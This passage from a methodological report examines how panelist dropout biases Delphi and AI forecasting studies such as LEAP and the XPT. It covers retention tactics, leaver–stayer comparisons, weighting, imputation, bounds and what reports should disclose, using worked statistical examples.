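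Experiments are also inconclusive. Wagner and colleagues describe a survey by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which people who got short questionnaires every two weeks kept responding at a higher rate than people who got full-length ones every four weeks. Saw (2025) found no overall difference between two-week and four-week invitations. Toepoel and Lugtig (2022) split a survey into parts and found that both response and dropout increased.

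Organisers can also reduce the work within each survey. LEAP gives panelists background information and past figures for each question, which saves them from looking these up, but any mistake then reaches the whole panel. In a question about the share of American work hours that generative AI assists, LEAP gave a past figure of 2%. The researchers who produced that estimate later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Forecasters who anchored on the old figure may have forecast too low.

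The gap between rounds is a similar compromise. It has to be long enough for the organiser to summarise the answers and for panelists to rest, but short enough that panelists don't forget their reasoning or change jobs and lose their old email address. Saeri and colleagues ran one round a month, and Hermelijn and colleagues planned to keep each round open for four weeks. Giving all the dates at the start lets busy people plan around them, and asking for a second email address takes almost no effort and helps the organiser reach panelists who change jobs.

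### Reminders

Hermelijn and colleagues planned weekly emails to anyone who had not yet completed the round. Reminders generally increase response, according to Wagner and colleagues. Changing the medium may help only some people. In a large British household survey, text message invitations did not raise the overall response rate, but they helped among people under 35 and people who had responded inconsistently before. An AI panel is likely to include some people from both groups.

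The content of messages to panelists matters too. Fumagalli and colleagues (2013) sent busy members of a household survey materials written for busy people, which increased participation. Organisers of an AI forecasting study could do the same by telling panelists how long the remaining questions will take and letting them save a half-finished survey. They could also ask Kolenikov and colleagues' question about future participation and contact anyone whose answer falls between rounds. Kolenikov and colleagues list interventions for the panelists at highest risk of leaving as a next step, so it is not yet clear that early contact would keep them.

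Personal messages probably work better than automatic ones, but if organisers send them only to the most famous panelists or to people they know, the panel will gradually come to resemble their own circle. Very persistent reminders may produce rushed answers. Organisers can check whether people who replied after several reminders wrote less or changed fewer forecasts than people who replied at once.

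### Pre-filled answers

The pre-filled answers that Saeri and colleagues used probably kept some panelists who would have quit if given a blank form. But keeping a pre-filled answer takes less effort than changing it, so a panelist who has new doubts about a forecast may leave it alone.

A blank form has the opposite problem. People may forget their earlier answers and could change them by accident, which the organiser might mistake for a response to the feedback. Showing the old answer beside an empty box would avoid both problems but require more typing. A compromise with less typing is to pre-fill the answer but make panelists choose "keep" or "change" for each one. Some would click "keep" without thinking, but the organiser could at least distinguish them from people who never reached the question. In a long survey, doing this for the few forecasts that matter most would be enough.

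### People who miss a round

The plan by Hermelijn and colleagues excludes anyone who misses the four-week deadline from later rounds. The advantage is that everyone in the last round has seen the same feedback. But if too few people had replied, the researchers would extend the deadline and contact the missing panelists individually. Whether a late panelist stays in the study therefore depends partly on how many others replied on time. A short grace period for everyone would be fairer and make dropout easier to interpret.

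Excluding people who miss a round shrinks the panel more as the number of rounds grows. Suppose 100 people answer the first round, and each has an independent 10% chance of missing any later round. In a three-round study, about 81 would answer the last round if the organiser excluded anyone who had missed one, compared with 90 if everyone could return. In a year of monthly surveys, the figures would be about 31 and 90. A standing panel like LEAP can hardly function unless it lets people return.

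Panelists who return after missing a round have missed some of the discussion, which matters in a study of persuasion. If a forecaster skipped the round in which the other side presented its case, their unchanged forecast is weak evidence that the case was unpersuasive. The organiser can send returning panelists the summary they missed, ask whether they read it, and record the missed round so that analysts can separate them from those who completed every round.

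Replacing dropouts with new recruits restores the panel's size, but the recruits' earlier opinions are unknown. Matching recruits to dropouts by profession would do little to solve this in LEAP, where most disagreement is within professions. Recruits recommended by existing panelists may be easier to find and more likely to stay, but they may also share the views of whoever recommended them.

A newcomer to a Delphi study should answer the original questions before seeing anyone else's answers. Otherwise the organiser can't tell what that person thought independently. In a standing panel, adding a new group at a planned date is better than replacing people one at a time. The organiser can then report the original members' forecasts separately and compare the two groups to see whether long service has changed how people answer.

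### Experiments that AI panels could run

A trial of about 400 people, split evenly between two payment schemes, would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in retention from 80% to 90%. LEAP's early panel of experts and superforecasters was about that size, so a similar panel would be large enough for such a trial. The trial would probably miss a gain of only a few percentage points.

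Randomising reminders or pre-filled answers would be cheaper, since neither requires paying people different amounts. An organiser could test both in the same panel by assigning each independently. Besides counting who returned, the organiser should compare how many forecasts people changed, how much they wrote, and how the people retained under each scheme had answered in round 1. A completion bonus that kept 10% more of the panel would not be worth the money if the extra people only resubmitted their old forecasts.

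## Testing and correcting results for dropout

When panelists drop out, an organiser can first compare those who left with those who stayed, then measure how much the people who answered both rounds changed their forecasts. The organiser can adjust the averages after that, because the right adjustment depends on who left. Finally, the organiser can estimate how different the results could be if the adjustment's assumptions are wrong.

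### Comparing leavers with stayers

The comparison should match each leaver's last answer with the stayers' answers from the same round. If someone leaves after round 2, comparing their round 2 forecast with the stayers' round 3 forecasts would mix differences of opinion with any revisions the stayers made after round 2.

Hermelijn and colleagues planned to make this comparison after each round, separately for surgeons and for other specialists. Separating groups matters for AI panels too, because pooling the XPT's experts and superforecasters would probably make the leavers look more worried about AI even if leavers and stayers agreed within each group.

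The test in that plan, the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, uses only the order of the answers, so a few very high forecasts can't dominate the result. The analyst ranks all the answers from lowest to highest, adds up the leavers' ranks, and checks how often chance alone would produce a total at least that far from the expected one. Suppose three leavers forecast 1%, 20% and 40%, and three stayers forecast 2%, 5% and 10%. The leavers' ranks are 1, 5 and 6, which add up to 12, compared with an expected 10.5. Of the 20 ways to pick three ranks out of six, seven give a total of 12 or more, so chance alone would produce a total that high 35% of the time. With only six people, no result could reach the usual 5% threshold, because even if the leavers had the three highest ranks, a result that extreme in either direction would occur by chance one time in ten.

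Like a comparison of averages, the rank-sum test can miss dropout from both ends of a panel. In the invented panel of 20, three people at 1% and three at 40% left. Their ranks add up to exactly the total expected by chance, although their departure cut the interquartile range from 22 points to 5. The analyst can catch this by ranking people by their distance from the group's median. The leavers' total is then so high that chance would produce it less than 1% of the time. *A protocol for the development of core outcome sets for effectiveness trials* (MacLennan, Wintner and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler check planned for Delphi studies on kidney cancer, which compares the standard deviations of completers' and non-completers' scores as well as the averages. In the invented panel, the standard deviation is 19.5 points among the leavers and 12.1 among the stayers.

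### When a null result means little

A test may miss a real difference between leavers and stayers if either group is too small. The table shows the approximate chance that a test at the 5% significance level will detect a difference of half a standard deviation between the two groups' average answers.

| Comparison | Leavers | Stayers | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hermelijn and colleagues, one group after round 1, at the planned minimum size | 5 | 16 | 15% |
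| Saeri and colleagues, the risk with the fewest raters, if a fifth of them left | 7 | 27 | 21% |
| A panel of 50 that loses a fifth of its members | 10 | 40 | 28% |
| XPT experts | 41 | 39 | 60% |
| Saeri and colleagues, if everyone had rated the same risk | 58 | 214 | 92% |

If the XPT experts who stayed differed from those who dropped out by half a standard deviation, the average forecast of those who stayed would be about a quarter of a standard deviation away from the original group's. The test would still miss a difference that large between stayers and dropouts four times in ten.

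Some researchers nevertheless plan to ignore dropout if a test finds no evidence of bias. In *Developing a Core Outcome Set for Assessing Clinical Safety Outcomes*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a two-round Delphi study of about 50 prostate cancer specialists. They plan to compare the average scores of people who did and did not complete both rounds, and to disregard the missing data if they find no attrition bias. If fewer than 80% responded, they would extend the deadline or invite other people. If exactly 80% responded, they would be comparing about 10 people who dropped out with 40 who stayed, and a standard significance test would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about seven times in ten.

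A confidence interval is more informative than a finding of "no significant difference". Suppose the XPT's 41 leavers and 39 stayers had given identical average forecasts in the first stage. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying difference would still run from about −0.45 to +0.45 standard deviations. Multiplying these limits by the 51% dropout rate gives a possible composition effect of up to 0.23 standard deviations in either direction. An organiser who has decided in advance how large a shift would matter can then check whether the interval excludes a shift of that size.

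Testing many questions also increases the risk of false alarms. Saeri and colleagues asked about 24 risks. An analyst who ran 24 independent tests at the 5% threshold would have a 71% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if dropout were unrelated to panelists' views. Dividing the threshold by 24 prevents most of these false alarms, but it would cut the chance of detecting a half-standard-deviation difference among the XPT's experts from 60% to about 20%. It is better to choose two or three important questions before looking at the data, or to combine related questions into one score.

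Even with a very large panel, these tests can't show whether answers are missing not at random, because the only answers available from leavers are those they gave before dropping out.

### Following the same people

A matched comparison removes the effect of changes in panel membership from an apparent change in results, as in LEAP's eighth wave. The Forecasting Research Institute published that wave's results in June 2026 under a title about forecasters updating their AI timelines, but the repeated question was about AI's effect on society. The post reports the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence but gives no earlier forecast from the panel to compare it with.

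The rise in expected impact among the same people also appears in the outcomes they considered most likely. The share of matched experts who considered a "technology of the century" most likely grew from 38% to 53%. Among matched superforecasters, the most common choice rose from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". The public's average forecast rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25 on the ten-level scale.

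Other figures in the same post describe everyone who answered the eighth wave, so readers can easily make an unmatched comparison by accident. In the eighth wave, experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact would reach at least level 9, a "technology of the millennium". Murphy and colleagues reported 32% for the first wave. The three-point rise could come from people changing their minds, a change in who answered, or differences in how the organisers weighted the answers.

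Matching also makes estimates of change more precise, because each person's later forecast usually resembles their earlier one. Suppose forecasts on the ten-level scale have a standard deviation of one level, and 200 people answer in each round. If different people answer each time, the estimated change has a standard error of 0.10 levels. If the same people answer both times and their two forecasts have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error falls to about 0.055, so a rise of 0.20 levels would be much stronger evidence of a real change.

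The matched figures provide no direct evidence about people who left, but an analyst can calculate how far those people's forecasts would have had to move to cancel the result. The matched experts' average rose by 0.20 levels. If the matched experts were two-thirds of those who answered the first wave, the missing third would have had to lower their forecasts by an average of 0.40 levels to cancel the rise. That is possible, but the leavers would have had to move twice as far as the stayers, in the opposite direction. LEAP's organisers could also compare the matched experts' first-wave average, 7.86, with that of every expert who answered the first wave. Any gap is the composition effect.

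Once a question has been asked three or more times, the analyst has to choose which respondents to compare across waves. Including only people who answered every time follows a single group, but that group shrinks as waves are added. Matching respondents between each pair of consecutive waves keeps more people, but the changes from 2025 to 2026 and from 2026 to 2027 then describe different groups, and their sum may not equal the change for either group. Murphy and colleagues plan to repeat LEAP's recurring questions once a year, so this choice will soon arise.

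Murphy and colleagues found two earlier matched surveys of AI researchers, both from 2022. One is by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, and the other is by Stein-Perlman and Grace. Each linked some respondents to their answers in a survey that Grace and colleagues published in 2018.

### Weighting by the chance of staying

A matched comparison estimates how forecasts changed among the people who stayed. To estimate what the whole original panel would now say, an analyst must assume something about the people who left. A hypothetical panel of 100 people forecasting the chance of an AI catastrophe shows how the main methods differ. In this example, people with high forecasts leave more often, and those who stay raise their forecasts.

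| Round 1 forecast | Started | Stayed | Round 1 mean | Stayers' round 2 mean | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 10% | 60 | 48 (80%) | 4% | 5% | 1.25 |
| 10% or more | 40 | 20 (50%) | 25% | 30% | 2 |

For simplicity, this example assumes that leavers and stayers in the same row had the same average forecast in round 1. Concern rose in both rows, but comparing the whole panel's mean in round 1 with the stayers' mean in round 2 shows no change, because both are 12.4%. A matched comparison, which uses only the 68 stayers in both rounds, shows their mean rising from 10.2% to 12.4%.

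Inverse-probability weighting gives each panelist who stayed a weight of one divided by the estimated chance that someone like them would stay. Half of the panelists with high forecasts stayed, so each one who stayed counts as two people. Of those with low forecasts, 80% stayed, so each one who stayed counts as 1.25. The weighted mean is (60 × 5% + 40 × 30%) ÷ 100, or 15%.

The weighted mean of 15% is correct if the leavers would have answered like the stayers who started with similar forecasts. If the 20 missing people with high forecasts would instead have raised them to 50%, the full panel's mean would be 19%, and weighting would have corrected less than half of the error. If those 20 would have said 10%, the full panel's mean would be 11%, and the unweighted 12.4% would be closer to it than the weighted 15%.

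Analysts usually estimate each person's chance of staying with a logistic regression, a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome. Useful predictors might include the person's field, earlier forecasts, time spent on the survey and any missed rounds. In a study with three rounds, the analyst can multiply the chances for each step. Someone with an 80% chance of returning for round 2, and then a 90% chance of returning for round 3, has a 72% chance of completing both and gets a weight of 1/0.72, or about 1.4.

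A small panel can support only a few predictors, and large weights make the results unstable. Analysts commonly estimate how many equally weighted answers would give the same precision by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, the 68 weighted answers are about as precise as 65 equally weighted ones. But if only two of the 40 people with high forecasts had stayed, each would get a weight of 20, and the 50 remaining answers would be about as precise as 11 equally weighted ones. Analysts often cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate more stable but leaves some of the bias uncorrected. If nobody with a high forecast had stayed, weighting could not have represented that group.

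### Matching known totals

LEAP's organisers correct for non-response at entry by raking, which means choosing weights so that the experts who answered match known totals for a larger group. Here the larger group is the people they first invited, and the totals cover experience, age, gender, continent, education, affiliation with effective altruism and employment at a top AI lab. The organisers also give computer science, economics, industry and policy equal weight.

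The calculation adjusts for one characteristic at a time. In LEAP's first wave, experts with ties to effective altruism were twice as common among respondents as in the target, so the first step could halve their weight and raise everyone else's by about a fifth. The next step might more than double the weight of people at top AI labs. That could move the share with ties to effective altruism away from its target again, so the calculation cycles through the characteristics until the weights stabilize.

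Murphy and colleagues report how closely the weighted panel matched its targets:

| Characteristic of LEAP's experts | Target | Before weighting | After weighting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average age | 40 years | 37 years | 40 years |
| Average experience | 14 years | 12 years | 13 years |
| Affiliated with effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
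| Has a postgraduate degree | 75% | 77% | 79% |

The weights made the panel more like the target on most characteristics, though slightly less like it on education. They had little effect on the forecasts. In each of the first three waves, the typical change in the experts' median forecast was zero. The largest change on any question was 0.38 standard deviations, in the second wave.

This small effect is reassuring only if the characteristics are related to people's views. For example, panelists in LEAP's four fields gave similar forecasts, so changing the balance between fields could hardly change the results. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their characteristics might not capture all the variation in opinion.

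The same limitation applies when an organiser rakes to correct for dropout. Suppose the invented panel of 100 has 50 economists and 50 computer scientists, with the same mix of high and low forecasts and the same pattern of dropout in each field. Each field keeps 34 people. Because the fields are still equal in size, raking by field gives everyone the same weight, so the mean stays at 12.4% and the loss of people with high forecasts goes uncorrected.

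The leavers gave at least one forecast, however, so an organiser correcting for dropout has information that was missing at entry. The organiser can rake the remaining panelists to match the original panel's mix of round 1 forecasts as well as its mix of fields. In the example, this restores the original split of 60 low forecasts to 40 high ones and gives a mean of 15%, the same as inverse-probability weighting. Both methods can give the wrong mean if the leavers later changed their minds differently from the stayers.

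### Filling in the missing answers

The simplest way to fill the gaps is to carry the last answer forward, copying each leaver's most recent forecast into every later round. In the invented panel, this gives a round 2 mean of 13.9%. If the leavers would have revised their forecasts like the stayers, the true mean is 15%, so this method captures only about 60% of the real increase.

Carrying old forecasts forward is most plausible when rounds are close together and nothing relevant has happened in between, which is hard to assume in AI forecasting. Over the nine months between LEAP's first and eighth waves, 26% of the matched experts and superforecasters moved their forecast of AI's impact by more than one level. Carrying their first answers forward would have missed those changes, and there is little reason to think it would work better for panelists who left. The method also makes the results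 look too precise because it treats old forecasts as new evidence.

Multiple imputation fills in each missing forecast several times to reflect uncertainty about what the person would have said. The analyst first models how the stayers' round 2 forecasts depend on recorded information, such as field and round 1 forecast. The analyst then uses the model to draw a plausible round 2 forecast for each leaver, with some random variation, and repeats this to produce perhaps 20 completed datasets. Finally, the analyst calculates the result in each dataset and averages the 20 results.

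The variation between the completed datasets shows how much uncertainty the missing answers add. Suppose the standard error of the mean is 2 points within each dataset, and the 20 means have a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard formula adds the two variances, after multiplying the variance between datasets by 1 + 1/20 to allow for the limited number of datasets. The total variance is 4 + 1.05 = 5.05, so the standard error is about 2.2 points, compared with the 2 points an analyst would report after filling the gaps only once.

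In the invented panel, multiple imputation using round 1 forecasts would give a mean of about 15%. Inverse-probability weighting gives the same figure because both methods assume that people who left resemble those who stayed and had the same recorded history. The matching results are therefore not independent evidence for this assumption. Imputation is more convenient when people skip scattered questions, since it can use their other answers from the same round.

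Imputation can also fail because the analyst chooses a poor model. A panel might contain one camp near 2% and another near 60%. A model that draws forecasts from a bell curve around the overall average would fill in many answers near 30%, where no panelist's forecast lies, and might produce probabilities below zero. Filling each gap with the answer of a similar panelist who stayed avoids both problems, provided enough similar panelists remain.

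Analysts can test how much a result depends on the assumption that leavers resemble stayers by shifting the leavers' imputed answers. In the example, 32% of the panel left, so lowering the leavers' imputed forecasts by 10 points lowers the panel's mean by 3.2 points. The estimated increase since round 1 would disappear only if the leavers' forecasts were at least about 8 points lower than the model predicts. Someone who knows the field can then judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

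### Bounds that assume nothing about the leavers

An analyst can calculate the highest and lowest possible percentage of panelists who agree with an item without modeling those who dropped out. Suppose all 272 experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues had rated the same item, and 193 (an invented figure) of the 214 who completed all three rounds agreed with it.

| What the 58 leavers would have said | People agreeing | Agreement in the original panel |
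|---|---:|---:|
| None would have agreed | 193 of 272 | 71% |
| Half would have agreed | 222 of 272 | 82% |
| All would have agreed | 251 of 272 | 92% |

Agreement is 90% among the finishers but could be from 71% to 92% in the original panel. The width of this range always equals the dropout rate, here 21 percentage points.

This uncertainty matters only if it could change the conclusion. If the organisers had set a threshold of 70%, the panel would pass even in the worst case. With a threshold of 90%, it would pass only if at least 52 of the 58 leavers had also agreed. Saeri and colleagues used a demanding rule for ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, requiring at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. Bounds for such a rule are harder to calculate because the missing answers could also move the median.

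Whether these bounds suit the real study depends on whether its final results include the 58 people who left. The abstract attributes the ratings to 272 experts, while the conclusion refers to "over 200 experts", which could mean all 272 or only the 214 who finished. If the results include only finishers, bounds like these would show how much the leavers could have changed the results. Results that include the leavers' earlier ratings rely on carrying answers forward. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers can check how many people contributed to the final ratings.

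The same method works for average probabilities, because forecasts can't go below 0% or above 100%, but the range is often too wide to be useful. The panel's average probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years under business as usual was 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. Suppose this average covered only finishers, and 21% of the people who rated that risk had left. The original panel's average would be about 17% if everyone who left would have said 0%, and about 38% if they would all have said 100%.

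Medians often have narrower bounds than means, because an extreme forecast affects a median no more than a moderately high one does. With 21% dropout, the original panel's median must lie between about the 36th and 64th percentiles of the finishers' answers. Once more than half of a panel has left, the finishers' answers no longer limit what the original median could be. This would be true of the XPT's 80 experts if all 41 who did not complete every stage were absent from the last one.

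An organiser can narrow the bounds by adding a modest assumption. In the invented example, assuming that at least half of the leavers would have agreed raises the minimum from 71% to 82%. For forecasts, the organiser might assume that no leaver would have moved more than 10 points from their last answer. If 21% of the panel had left, the average would then be within about 2 points of the one calculated by carrying the leavers' last answers forward.

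## What a report should say about dropout

Readers can do much of this checking themselves, but only if the organisers publish the figures they need. Three checklists from health research cover Delphi studies and are the nearest thing to a standard. Palliative care researchers published CREDES in 2017, and *Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics* (Quinlan-Davidson, Cleverley and colleagues, 2025) reprints it. DEWISS, a German-speaking network of Delphi researchers, developed DELPHISTAR, and *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* (Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues, 2024) describes how. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* covers all formal consensus methods in biomedicine.

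| Does the checklist ask for this? | CREDES | DELPHISTAR | ACCORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response in each round | Yes | Yes, including the number invited | Yes |
| Results of each round | Yes | Yes | Final results only |
| Panelists' backgrounds in each round | Once only | No | Yes |
| Incentives for taking part | No | No | Yes |
| Reasons for leaving | No | No | No |
| Earlier answers of those who left | No | No | No |
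| Public data | No | No | No |

A study could satisfy all three checklists without showing whether the people who left disagreed with those who stayed. *The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017), a manual for developing core outcome sets, advises comparing the earlier scores of leavers and stayers within each group after every round. It also suggests that a response rate of about 80% in each group is usually satisfactory. If that standard were applied to each round separately, a three-round panel could lose 36% of its members and still meet it.

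DELPHISTAR nearly included a further item on how authors handled refusals and dropouts, for example by sending reminders or analysing non-response. The network put its draft to a panel of Delphi researchers and kept the items that at least 75% of them rated 6 or 7 out of 7 for importance. In the last round, 41 of 56 panelists (73%) rated this item that highly, one too few. But 91 people had completed the first round. Support in that original panel could have been anywhere from 45% to 84%, depending on how the 35 who left would have voted, so dropout may have changed the outcome.

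### How often published studies comply

Most Delphi studies report how many people took part, but far fewer report response rates for every round. Schifano and Niederberger reviewed 287 health studies and found that the number of participants was missing or unclear for the first round in 4% and for the last round in 5%. *Using and Reporting the Delphi Method for Selecting Healthcare Quality Indicators*, an older review of 80 studies, found response rates for every round in only 39%.

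These two results are compatible, because calculating a response rate requires both the number of people invited and the number who answered. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, which summarises earlier reviews, mentions a review of 48 medical studies that reported the number invited less and less often as the rounds went on. Readers need that number most in the later rounds, since organisers often invite only the people who answered the previous one.

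Studies may be more likely to report response rates when those rates are high. Among the 31 studies that gave a rate for every round, the median response rate in the last round was 88%. If researchers who lose half their panel are less willing to publish the figure, the typical study's rate is lower.

Until recently, very few studies compared the panelists who left with those who stayed. In 2017, Williamson and colleagues knew of only one core outcome study that had done so, though many others were planning to. Schifano and Niederberger found that authors usually did not discuss why panelists had left.

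Studies also use different denominators for response rates. Gargon and colleagues wanted to compare response rates across core outcome studies, but some studies divided the number of first-round responses by the number of people invited and others by the number who had agreed to take part. So they analysed second rounds instead and excluded studies that gave only a percentage.

A table of counts helps readers catch mistakes that they could not detect from a response rate alone. *A Delphi survey to determine how educational interventions for evidence-based practice should be reported* gives a response rate of 97% for its fourth round. Its table lists 22 authors and 5 editors in that round, which is 27 of the 34 people still on the panel, or 79%. The text also says that 27 people answered all four rounds, so the table's fourth-round row may count only those people rather than everyone who answered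 the fourth round.

Tables of dropout by group can mislead if panelists describe their own backgrounds again in each round. In ACCORD's panel, six journal editors answered the second round and eight answered the third, although the organisers had invited only second-round respondents to the third. Panelists could choose more than one background, so some must have described themselves differently between rounds. Organisers can avoid this by recording each person's group once, at the start.

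The report should also say whether people who missed a round could come back. Schifano and Niederberger cite an experiment by Boel and colleagues in which the response rate was 61% among people invited to every round and 46% among those invited only if they had answered the previous round. Two studies that differ only in this policy could therefore publish quite different retention figures.

A report is more useful if it also describes how hard the organisers worked to keep panelists. Veugelers, Gaakeer and colleagues (2020), in *Improving design choices in Delphi studies in medicine*, report that all 20 of their Dutch emergency physicians answered all eight rounds. A former chairman of the physicians' national society had recruited the panel by telephone, and in each round the team sent up to four reminders and made up to two calls. An organiser who plans to send one automatic email should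 not expect the same result.

Publishing a checklist doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Niederberger and colleagues write that CREDES did not fundamentally improve reporting, and they expect DELPHISTAR's success to depend partly on whether journals require it. According to *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, published in 2025, no Delphi guideline was yet in wide use.

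### What the AI exercises disclose

For an AI forecasting panel, six disclosures would cover most of what a reader needs:

- the number of people invited and the number who answered, for each round and group
- why people left, including how many gave no reason
- how those who left had answered before leaving
- which people each published figure includes
- changes between rounds among the people who answered both
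- data that other researchers can analyse

The European policy Delphi has the best table of counts. Ojanen and colleagues list respondents by category in both rounds and give the total number who returned for the second. The number returning in each category would also have shown where the losses were. They compared returning panelists' answers with newcomers' answers and saw no systematic differences. This helps in judging the effect of the newcomers, but it doesn't show whether the people who left had held different views from those who stayed.

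LEAP's organisers deserve credit for publishing how much completions fell from wave to wave, including the unflattering fall after the first wave, and for breaking down the later fall by group. But the figures show only net changes, as percentages of counts that LEAP does not publish. LEAP's reporting is strongest on matched results, where it compares the first and eighth waves.

The public data from Saeri and colleagues may be more useful than any table. If the files link each person's answers across rounds, anyone can compare, for each risk, the answers of people who left with those of people who finished. The paper is less clear about whether its headline figures include the people who left, and a sentence in the methods would clarify this.

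The XPT's organisers reported how many people in each group completed every stage, but the starting numbers are easy to get wrong. A post that Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts at the start, the reverse of the numbers that fit the tournament's surveys. This swap changes dropout from 19% to 10% among superforecasters and from 51% to 56% among experts. A table of both groups' sizes at all four stages would have made the error obvious and shown when people left.

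### Two versions of the XPT paper

The XPT's organisers released their results as a working paper in August 2023. The Unjournal (2024), which organises public reviews of research, evaluated that paper, and Karger and colleagues published a journal article on the tournament in 2025.

*Deep Analysis*, an AI-generated comparison posted online, quotes what the working paper and the article say about dropout. In the quoted passage from the working paper, the organisers call the project time-consuming and put dropout at roughly 34%. The quoted passage from the article is a footnote that gives the number of finishers in each group and says that the relevant analyses include forecasts from people who left.

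*Deep Analysis* concludes that the article discusses dropout less than the working paper did and adds no formal analysis of whether dropout biased the results. The page warns that its content is unverified, so neither conclusion should count as established. Even if the article's discussion is shorter, it may be just as informative. The footnote is the more useful of the two quoted passages because it separates the groups and shows whose forecasts are in the results.

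*Deep Analysis* quotes a question from The Unjournal's evaluation: "Did they adequately consider the potential for attrition bias?" The question doesn't specify what analysis would be adequate, but *Deep Analysis* treats it as a suggestion that the organisers ignored. *Deep Analysis* also reports that the organisers had sent The Unjournal no written reply. The article may already have been under review at the journal, so the lack of a reply is weak evidence about whether they took the point seriously.

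The organisers could still answer the question in a paragraph comparing leavers' and finishers' first-stage forecasts within each group.

### When a group is too small to publish

The second round of the European policy Delphi had only one respondent from industry. A table of that round's answers by category would have shown one person's opinions, and colleagues who knew that this person had taken part could have worked out whose they were.

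*Conducting Delphi surveys in medical education research* recommends naming the experts who consent, to acknowledge the time they gave, but naming them adds to the risk of identification. Organisers also can't promise complete anonymity if they want to measure dropout. ACCORD asks authors to state whom anonymity applied to and how they protected it. In the European study, for example, panelists were unaware of each other, but the researchers checked who had responded twice.

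Besides merging small groups, organisers can decide in advance not to publish answers for any group of fewer than, say, ten people. They also have to check that readers can't recover a hidden answer by subtraction. Suppose a panel of 19 has a mean forecast of 30%, and the organisers add that it would be 28% without the one panelist from industry. The 19 forecasts add up to 570 and the other 18 to 504, so the industry panelist's forecast was 66%. It would be safer to say only that leaving this person out did not change any conclusion.

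Protecting panelists' privacy may also improve the forecasts. *Deep Analysis* quotes a passage from the XPT article in which the organisers suggest that people find it easier to change their minds in private. Some panelists may stick to their first answer if they expect readers to be able to trace their revisions.

### A specimen report

Reporting all this takes little space, as an invented three-round panel shows. The organisers ask AI researchers, economists and policy specialists whether they agree that AI will do most AI research without human help by 2035. Before round 1, the organisers decide to declare consensus if at least 75% agree in round 3.

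| People | AI researchers | Economists | Policy specialists | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Invited | 150 | 100 | 50 | 300 |
| Answered round 1 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| Answered round 2 | 52 | 28 | 18 | 98 |
| Answered round 3 | 48 | 24 | 18 | 90 |

| People who agreed | AI researchers | Economists and policy specialists | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Round 1, everyone | 42 of 60 | 30 of 60 | 72 of 120 (60%) |
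| Round 1, those who later left | 5 of 12 | 4 of 18 | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Round 1, those who finished | 37 of 48 | 26 of 42 | 63 of 90 (70%) |
| Round 3, those who finished | 39 of 48 | 31 of 42 | 70 of 90 (78%) |

The second table merges economists with policy specialists because only two policy specialists dropped out. If both had disagreed in round 1, an entry of "0 of 2" would have revealed each person's answer. Readers could have worked out that entry even if it had been omitted, by subtracting the figures for policy specialists who finished from the figures for all those who started.

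The accompanying paragraph could read:

> Of the 300 people invited, 120 answered round 1, and 90 of them (75%) answered all three rounds. People who missed a round could not return. Of the 30 who left, 11 cited lack of time, four had changed jobs and could not be reached, two objected to the questions, and 13 gave no reason. The eight who left after round 2 had not changed their answers since round 1. Agreement among the 90 finishers rose from 70% to 78%, passing the 75% threshold for consensus, as nine people changed from disagreeing to agreeing and two changed the other way. If those who left had kept their last answers, agreement in the original panel would be 66%. If they had changed their minds at the same rates as finishers who began with the same answer, it would be about 71%. Both figures are below the threshold, so the consensus applies only to the finishers. The public data file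 contains every answer, linked across rounds by a random number, but not panelists' professions.

Total agreement rose by 18 percentage points between rounds 1 and 3. The tables show that 10 of those points came from dropout, which readers could not tell from the totals alone. Agreement among the finishers was already 70% in round 1, compared with 60% for the whole panel. Discussion and reflection can account for at most the other 8 points.

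A reader can also work out what it would take for the claim of consensus to hold in the original panel, where 90 of the 120 members would have to agree. Since 70 finishers agree, 20 of the 30 people who left would have to agree as well, but only nine did when they last answered. At least 11 of the 21 who disagreed, or more than half, would have had to change their minds. Only a third of the finishers who disagreed in round 1 did so.

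Now suppose that 21 of the 30 leavers had agreed in round 1, instead of nine, and that the finishers' answers were the same. Agreement in the original panel would be 76% if the leavers had kept their answers, and 78% if they had changed their minds at the same rates as the finishers. The claim would then hold under both assumptions. The number of dropouts and the final 78% are the same as before, so a reader can tell the two cases apart only from the leavers' earlier answers.
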